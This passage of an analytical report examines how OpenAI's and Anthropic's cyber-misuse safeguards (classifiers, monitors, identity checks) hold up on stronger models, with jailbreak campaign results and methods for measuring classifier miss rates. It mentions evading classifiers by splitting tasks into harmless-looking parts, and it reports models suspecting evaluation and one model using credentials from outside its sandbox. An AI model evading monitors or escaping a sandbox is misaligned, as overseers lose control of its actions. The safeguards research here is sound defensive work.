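| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

Testers reported only exchanges that they thought the reasoner should have blocked, so the 132 misses do not give a miss rate. The hours needed to find a universal jailbreak are also a poor measure of the safeguards' strength. Experts in the first campaign spent an average of 229 hours per complete universal jailbreak, whereas AISI needed about ten, and OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups succeeded faster. AISI's shorter time on GPT-5.5 may therefore reflect its experience with the earlier system. OpenAI changed the GPT-5.5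 safeguards after that test, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI used weaker models as stand-ins for the one it was about to release. Its two long campaigns tested the reasoner on GPT-5.2 Thinking and later GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI said that newer versions of Codex could change some results, "but likely not significantly". That expectation is close to the strong reading, and it is plausible because the reasoner is a separate language model that reads text. But OpenAI did not report repeating the campaigns on GPT-5.3-Codex. The new model passed 80% of the company's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, so the reasoner would have had more successful operations to judge.

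There is better evidence that knowledge of old attacks carries over. OpenAI tried known jailbreaks on Astra and found no material regressions. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks also produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, the browser benchmark that Anthropic used. Astra could solve that benchmark completely with looser safeguards, so lack of skill doesn't explain the result. But the search for new techniques succeeded, so knowledge of old attacks was not enough to block all new ones.

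### What changed at the Critical level

OpenAI has used identity checks since February, when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. At first, any logged-in user could use the model's advanced cyber skills by default, and only people who often used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI reserved large-scale vulnerability research and exploit chaining for verified users. Two weeks after releasing that model, it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure.

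OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cyber work, so even verified defenders had to wait. It planned to extend this access later through Daybreak Blue, a form of trusted access with looser blocks. It also applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky, refusing most of the dual-use work it allows other users to do.

The public version of Astra refuses most advanced requests, but so did GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed. The last column gives the share of tasks completed under Daybreak Blue that the default settings prevented, assuming any task completed by default would also succeed under Daybreak Blue.

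| Task and model | Default access | Daybreak Blue | Prevented by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% | 94% |
| Proof-of-concept exploits, Astra | 2.4% | 92% | 97% |
| Cyber red-teaming, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% | 88% |
| Cyber red-teaming, Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% | 90% |

The safeguards prevented slightly more of this work on the stronger model, which is encouraging. But the tests measure whether legitimate defenders can get help, so they don't show how the safeguards respond to people hiding their purpose. OpenAI had also improved the model's refusals and trained new activation classifiers, so the result fits the weak reading. Daybreak Blue still limits Astra, which completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary advanced cyber work, much of which the programme isn't meant to allow.

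#### Doubt about classifiers, or a division of labour?

OpenAI said it aimed to stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or attacking such systems from start to finish. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work. OpenAI said that some defensive work is dual-use and that it planned to allow more of this work by making the safeguards more precise and strengthening verification and accountability.

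These reasons mostly support using monitors to assess the request and identity checks to assess the user. OpenAI set up its identity programme seven months before it rated any model Critical, so the programme was not a response to a failure on Astra.

But by referring to more precise safeguards, OpenAI also admits that the current ones block too much legitimate work. The gradual rollout suggests further caution, because even defenders who were already verified had to wait. OpenAI may have wanted to see how the looser settings worked in a small group. It had warned in February that criminals might pass the vetting, and its threat model for Astra includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account.

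OpenAI released Astra and judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, so the restriction does not show that the company had lost confidence in its ability to block harmful requests. Daybreak Blue is a different configuration of Astra, so the public version still has the skills that OpenAI wants to withhold. OpenAI relies on the model's refusals and the monitors to keep those skills from everyone else. A developer that distrusted these safeguards would have reason to withhold the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

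### Compared with Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI now both use detectors that depend on the model's activations. Anthropic had probes on Opus 4.6 in February, and OpenAI first deployed activation classifiers in July. OpenAI also kept its older topic classifier running alongside them, so it can move this first-stage detector to a successor while it refits the activation classifiers.

Both companies also loosen some blocks for verified users but still prohibit the most harmful uses. Anthropic gives the model with its loosest safeguards a separate name, Mythos, while OpenAI changes Astra's settings according to the user's access and risk rating. Varying the settings by user makes recall harder to compare between models, as would the account trust signals that Anthropic is considering.

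OpenAI's February card gives recall and precision for the monitor itself, which makes the monitor's weaknesses easier to see than a block rate for the whole system does. Anthropic has published more comparisons between models than OpenAI has, including an automated attacker's success against several models and block rates on the same harmless traffic.

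## What a miss costs and what test would decide the question

A classifier can miss the same share of harmful requests on two models and still let through far more harm on one of them. A missed request does damage only if the model then completes the attack, and a stronger model does so more often. For any one kind of attack:

expected successful attacks = harmful attempts × miss rate × chance that the model succeeds

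### The same miss rate on stronger models

Anthropic's Firefox test gives figures for the last factor. Each model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and tries to turn one into a working exploit, with no safeguards running. Anthropic ran five trials on each of 50 categories of crash, or 250 per model. The table applies the results to 1,000 harmful attempts, of which the classifiers miss 1%, so ten reach the model. The last column gives the miss rate at which each model would produce as many exploits as Opus 4.8 does at 1%.

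| Model without safeguards | Trials with a full exploit | Expected exploits from 1,000 attempts | Miss rate for equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | 0.12 | 7.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 0.88 | 1% |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 5.2 | 0.17% |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 8.8 | 0.10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | 9.8 | 0.09% |

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, so a classifier that moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 with the same recall, as the strong reading requires, would let through about ten times as many exploits. Its miss rate would have to fall to about a tenth to keep harm at the same level.

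The success rate rises even more in the April plan's step from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5, by about 74-fold. A miss rate of 1% on Opus 4.7 would have to fall to about 0.014% on Fable 5 to keep the rate of successful exploits the same. The 74-fold figure is rough because Opus 4.7's 1.2% success rate comes from only three exploits in 250 trials. Allowing for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 25 to 350.

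#### What the Firefox test leaves out

The test runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's other defences, including the process sandbox that normally confines a compromised web page, so an exploit that passes would not by itself take over somebody's computer. The model also starts from known crashes, so the test does not measure whether it could have found the flaws itself.

The missing sandbox makes all the success rates too high for real attacks, but it could make the ratio between the models too low. If an attack required two exploits of this difficulty, and success on one did not affect the other, Opus 4.8 would manage both in 0.8% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 78%, which would widen the gap from tenfold to a hundredfold.

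The 250 trials also cover only 50 categories, and some flaws are easier to exploit than others. According to a wiki by hugobowne, Anthropic also reported its April results with the top two bugs removed, presumably to check how much a couple of easy flaws contributed. Mythos Preview's success rate on all the bugs is 72.4% in the wiki and 70.8% in the June system card, a small difference compared with the gaps between Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

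#### The ratio depends on the task

Other tests give very different ratios for the same two models. The OSS-Fuzz results below count successes at two levels, crashing a program and gaining the ability to write to its memory.

| Test and result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Ratio | Miss rate on Mythos 5 that matches 1% on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, a crash or better | 61.5% | 80.0% | 1.3 | 0.77% |
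| OSS-Fuzz, a memory write or better | 18.2% | 32.4% | 1.8 | 0.56% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 8.8% | 88.4% | 10 | 0.10% |
| ExploitBench, full exploit | 0.5% | 32.2% | 66 | 0.015% |

Mythos 5 is slightly better than Opus 4.8 at finding crashes and far better at finishing exploits. On the highest grade of OSS-Fuzz, which requires taking control of what the program does next, Mythos 5 succeeded on 13 targets and Opus 4.8 on none. For attacks like these, the classifier would have to miss nothing to keep harm from rising, because the older model caused no harm of this kind.

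A developer therefore can't choose one acceptable miss rate for all cyber requests. A classifier that misses 0.5% of requests on Fable 5 would allow about a third less harm from crash-finding than one that misses 1% on Opus 4.8, but about five times as many Firefox exploits.

### Attempts and alternatives

The number of harmful attempts also changes with the model, because attackers have more reason to try one that can complete the task, and a price cut lets them try more often. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the November version at $8 and $40, so the same budget buys 25% more tokens.

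Even a small miss rate can give a persistent attacker a good chance of success. If a classifier misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through, and someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. In practice the attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each block, and a developer may close the account after repeated blocks.

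Some attackers would have succeeded without the model. To count only the harm that the model adds, the last factor has to become a difference:

added attacks = harmful attempts × miss rate × (chance with the model − chance with other tools)

If other tools succeed on 8.8% of the Firefox tasks, ten misses on Opus 4.8 add no exploits, while ten on Mythos 5 add about eight. Once a freely available model succeeds on 80% of the tasks, ten misses on Mythos 5 add only 0.8. The harm added by a miss on a given model therefore tends to fall over time, which Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for.

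But the difference can be large for a new model. Anthropic says an unnamed security firm found that every other frontier model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found, Help Net Security reports. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in scans of Firefox. If an attacker's searches improved as much, the classifier would have to miss half as many of them to keep the attacker from finding more flaws.

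Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. Even if both miss the same share of prohibited requests, each miss may help an attacker more on the more capable model. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the new model has cyber safeguards similar to those on Opus 5.5 and that its underlying model has nearly saturated ExploitBench.

### What else changes the cost

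An attacker can benefit from a conversation that the classifier eventually blocks. In the Firefox test, models get half marks for controlling a processor register, an important step towards a full exploit. Anthropic found that Opus 5 got at least this far in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, although Mythos 5 finished far more exploits. An expert who can finish the exploit alone would therefore get nearly as much help from Opus 5 as from Mythos 5, but a beginner would get much less.

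Help given before a block could lead to more successful attacks than the misses do. At a 1% miss rate, the classifier blocks 990 of 1,000 attempts. If 1% of the blocked attackers can finish the exploit from what they already received, they produce 9.9 successful attacks, while the ten missed attempts on Mythos 5 produce 8.8. A miss rate that counts each conversation as either blocked or allowed would leave out the 9.9. Attackers may also split a task into parts that each look harmless, so harm can occur without the classifier misjudging any single request.

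Reviewing accounts later can reduce the harm from missed attacks. If investigators stop half of those attacks before they do damage, the expected harm halves. But faster models leave investigators less time. Fable 5.2's optional fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as fast, so an attack that took ten hours might take four, and a review that takes eight hours would come too late. After the June bypass, Anthropic announced a team to monitor its jailbreak reporting channels around the clock and promised to start deploying fixes immediately for the most severe cases. This gives attackers less time to exploit a reported weakness, but an attacker who keeps a method secret can go on using it.

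#### The cost of catching more

Suppose widening the safety margin catches seven more harmful requests and blocks 792 more harmless ones. At the Firefox success rates, the seven extra blocks would prevent about 0.6 exploits on Opus 4.8 and 6.2 on Mythos 5. The developer would block about 1,290 harmless requests for each exploit prevented on the weaker model, but about 130 on the stronger one. A developer could reasonably choose the higher threshold for Opus 4.8 and the lower one for Fable 5, even if the classifiers were equally accurate.

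The calculation treats every wrong block as equally harmful, which probably overstates the case for the wider margin. A defender who loses access to a stronger model loses more help. If wrong blocks and misses each did ten times as much harm on Fable 5, the best threshold would stay the same.

Anthropic can reduce the burden on defenders by giving them other ways to reach the model. Besides its verification programme, it lets Claude Enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. A company can then find flaws in its own code without Anthropic loosening the blocks on Fable for everyone.

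### How to count misses

All these calculations require a miss rate, which a developer can't work out from its record of blocked requests. It can estimate the rate by sending test requests, reviewing allowed traffic, comparing two detectors or running a newer classifier on old conversations. Each method fails to detect a different set of misses, so agreement between methods is better evidence than a large sample from one.

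#### Sending known harmful requests

The developer can mix requests that it knows to be harmful into ordinary traffic and count how many the system blocks. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent requests is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, this chance has to be no more than 5% when r is 0.001:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

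About 3,000 requests without a miss are therefore enough. For small miss rates, the number of requests needed is roughly three divided by the rate. If the system misses one or two requests, the developer needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

| Miss rate to rule out | Requests needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
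| 0.015% | 20,000 | 32,000 | 42,000 |

The rows show a 1% miss rate on Opus 4.8 and the miss rates on Mythos 5 that would match it for Firefox and ExploitBench. A stronger model therefore needs a better classifier and a much larger test to show that the classifier is good enough. A classifier that meets the standard can still fail the test. With a true miss rate of 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 3,000 requests.

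Rewording the same few attacks does not produce 3,000 independent cases. A common correction is:

effective cases = total cases ÷ (1 + (variants per task − 1) × correlation)

Here the correlation measures how similar the results are for variants of one task. With 50 tasks, 60 variants of each and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 cases provide only as much information as about 435 independent cases. If the system missed none, the developer could rule out miss rates above about 0.7%, rather than the 0.1% possible with 3,000 independent cases.

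Test requests also cover only the attacks that their writers thought of, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. If suspicion changes the model's replies or activations, a classifier may perform better or worse in the test than against real attackers. Requests modelled closely on real traffic would reduce this problem.

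#### Reviewing conversations that passed

Reviewing a random sample of allowed conversations can reveal attacks that nobody anticipated, but the sample has to be very large. If one allowed conversation in 100,000 is a miss, reviewers need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At one minute each, that takes 5,000 hours. To estimate the miss rate to within about 20%, they would need roughly 100 misses, which means reading ten million conversations.

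A language model could do the first reading. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, then in a sample of 300,000 it would flag about 300 harmless conversations and at most three harmful ones that the classifier had missed. People could manage to check that many, but they would not see any harmful conversation that the language model had judged harmless.

Reviewers can find a miss with far fewer reviews by searching suspicious traffic first. If one allowed conversation in 100,000 is a miss, and a monitoring probe flags the 1% of allowed conversations that contains 80% of the misses, then one flagged conversation in 1,250 is a miss. Reviewers need to read only about 3,750 of them to have a 95% chance of finding one. The other 99% of traffic contains the remaining fifth of the misses, at a rate of about one in 495,000, so the same chance of finding one there would take nearly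 1.5 million reviews. A developer that reviews only flagged conversations can count ordinary misses with relatively few reviews but will learn little about attacks that no detector flags.

The miss rate depends on how many harmful requests the system blocked as well as how many it missed. If reviewers estimate that 100 harmful requests got through and confirm that 900 of the blocked requests were harmful, the miss rate is 10%. It would be 1% if they confirmed 9,900 instead.

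#### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many harmful requests two detectors both missed:

total harmful requests ≈ (caught by A × caught by B) ÷ caught by both

Suppose detector A catches 900 harmful requests, detector B catches 800, and 720 of these are caught by both. The estimated total is 900 × 800 ÷ 720 = 1,000. Together the detectors caught 980 different requests, so both missed about 20, and A's recall is about 90%.

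The estimate assumes that the detectors err independently. If they tend to miss the same attacks, both might catch the same 780 of the 1,000 requests, with each detector's total unchanged. Together they would then catch 920 different requests and miss 80. But the formula would estimate a total of only 923, so the developer would conclude that about three escaped and that A's recall was 97.5%.

A probe and a text classifier that Anthropic trained on the same exchanges would probably share some mistakes, even though Cunningham and colleagues found that the two kinds of detector pick up different signals. Reports from victims might be a better second source, because they don't depend on the wording of a conversation.

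The text classifier on Fable 5 reads only what the probe escalates, so the capture-recapture formula would give the probe perfect recall whatever its real performance. To use the method, Anthropic would have to run the text classifier on a random sample of the conversations that the probe let through, or on all of them for a short time.

#### Running a newer classifier on old traffic

A developer can also run an improved classifier on conversations that an older one allowed. Suppose the older classifier correctly blocked 940 harmful requests. The newer one flags 500 of the conversations that passed, and reviewers confirm that 60 of them broke the rules in force at the time. The older classifier's recall was at most 940 ÷ 1,000, or 94%, because the newer one may have missed other violations.

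Anthropic already used traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to measure false positives on Fable 5.1. Checking the same conversations for misses would take some extra review but no new kind of data.

Running the old classifier on the new model's traffic would test the strong reading more directly. The developer would have to include the conversations that the new system blocked as well as those it allowed. But blocked conversations stop early, so the old classifier would see only the part before the block. If it would have flagged the attack a few turns later, the comparison would count a delay as a miss.

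### An experiment that would decide the question

In a controlled experiment, researchers can give both models the same tasks and keep the classifier fixed, which isn't possible with live traffic. Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 would be the best pair for judging the April plan, if Anthropic still has the classifier it used on Opus 4.7. The same design would work for any later model and its successor.

1. **Freeze the classifier.** Anthropic saves a text classifier trained only on requests to the weaker model and its replies, together with its threshold. None of the test tasks may appear in its training data.
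2. **Sort the tasks.** Both models attempt each harmful task ten times with no safeguards, using versions trained to help with any request. Tasks that both complete at least eight times form the shared group. Tasks that the stronger model completes at least eight times and the weaker one at most once form the successor-only group.
3. **Label everything under one set of rules.** Experts label the requests and replies as harmful, dual-use or benign without knowing which model wrote the replies. They report searches for software flaws separately, since those labels can change with the model.
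4. **Record complete conversations.** Both models work on the harmful tasks and on harmless tasks of similar length, with blocking switched off. The team then runs each classifier on the recordings and notes when it would have intervened.
5. **Compare error rates.** The team first measures recall and false positives at the old threshold. It then resets the threshold so that the classifier blocks the same share of harmless work on each model, such as 0.5%, and measures recall again.
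6. **Train two replacements.** One learns only from the new model's data. The other learns from the same new data and the old data as well.

In step 5, recall at the old threshold shows whether a developer could have used the classifier on the successor unchanged, while recall at an equal false positive rate shows whether the classifier can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones once the developer resets the threshold.

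The frozen probe needs a separate test because its weights fit only one model. The team could refit it using only the old exchanges, then compare it with a probe refitted on the new model's replies. This would show how well the old training text transfers, but even a perfect result would not satisfy the strong reading for the probe.

#### How to read the results

The recall figures below are invented, with every classifier set to the same false positive rate.

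| Classifier and model | Shared tasks | Successor-only tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, on Opus 4.7 | 95% | 80% |
| Frozen, on Fable 5 | 94% | 70% |
| Trained on new data only, on Fable 5 | 93% | 85% |
| Trained on old and new data, on Fable 5 | 97% | 92% |

In this example, the frozen classifier works almost as well as before on familiar tasks but misses 30% of the attacks that only Fable 5 can complete. It already missed 20% of the same attacks when Opus 4.7 attempted them and failed, so the tasks were hard to recognise even then. The additional ten points of misses come from the way Fable 5 carries out the attacks. The classifier trained on both old and new data has higher recall than the one trained on new data alone, so the old data still helps.

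Other patterns would support different conclusions.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Frozen recall and false positives hold steady on both groups of tasks at the old threshold | The strong reading |
| They hold steady on shared tasks, but recall falls on successor-only tasks | The strong reading for older kinds of attack only |
| Frozen recall falls, and adding the old data improves the new classifier | The weak reading |
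| Frozen recall falls, and the old data makes no difference or does harm | Neither reading, as far as training data is concerned |

If recall falls at the old threshold but recovers when the team resets it, the classifier can still tell prohibited requests from permitted ones, but its scores are no longer calibrated. That would count against the strong reading as stated, but the problem would be easy to fix. The result in the last row would not fully refute the weak reading, because Anthropic may have learned useful procedures on Opus 4.7 that a comparison of training data can't detect.

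The team should decide in advance how large a fall in recall it would accept, since a small test can easily fail to detect a real one. If true recall is 99% on both models, the team would need about 1,200 independent harmful tasks per model for an 80% chance of showing that recall has fallen by no more than one percentage point. To show this separately for shared and successor-only tasks, it would need that many in each group.

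Finding enough tasks may be the hardest part. ExploitGym, a public benchmark of real vulnerabilities, has 869 tasks across ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. thezvi reports that Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of them, so for that model the benchmark could supply at most 341 tasks that it can solve and its predecessor can't. Even if a classifier missed none of those 341, its true miss rate could still be nearly 0.9%. The team would have to write more tasks, including some in which the user doesn't state a harmful purpose.

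A fixed set of tasks also does not test attackers who adapt. In a second stage, the team could give the same automated attacker an equal number of attempts against each model, with the frozen classifier blocking in real time. Because the attacker's skill and budget would be the same for both models, a higher success rate on the successor-only tasks would be easier to interpret than the results of the stand-in bug bounty.

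#### Who could run it

Anthropic could run this experiment most easily because it has the models, the old conversations and versions of the models without safeguards. Help Net Security reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. An experiment that asks such a model to carry out attacks would need much stronger isolation.

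An outside body would have less to gain from a favourable result. In June, Anthropic promised selected US government partners early access to new models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and computing power for testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested Fable 5's safeguards. It could run this experiment before the next release if Anthropic also gave it the frozen classifier and the unguarded versions of both models.

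The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks would suit the longest tasks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 completed the whole attack on one of them, an office network called "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts. The institute would need to check how far the older model gets. A handful of networks can't supply thousands of independent cases, but they could show whether a classifier that detects short attacks also detects one that runs across many machines.

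University researchers could run a smaller version of this test on openly available models by training a text classifier on a weak model and then using it unchanged on a much stronger one. They could measure how much worse the classifier performs on the stronger model, though not the miss rate of Anthropic's system. They could publish the error rates and sample sizes without publishing the requests that got through.
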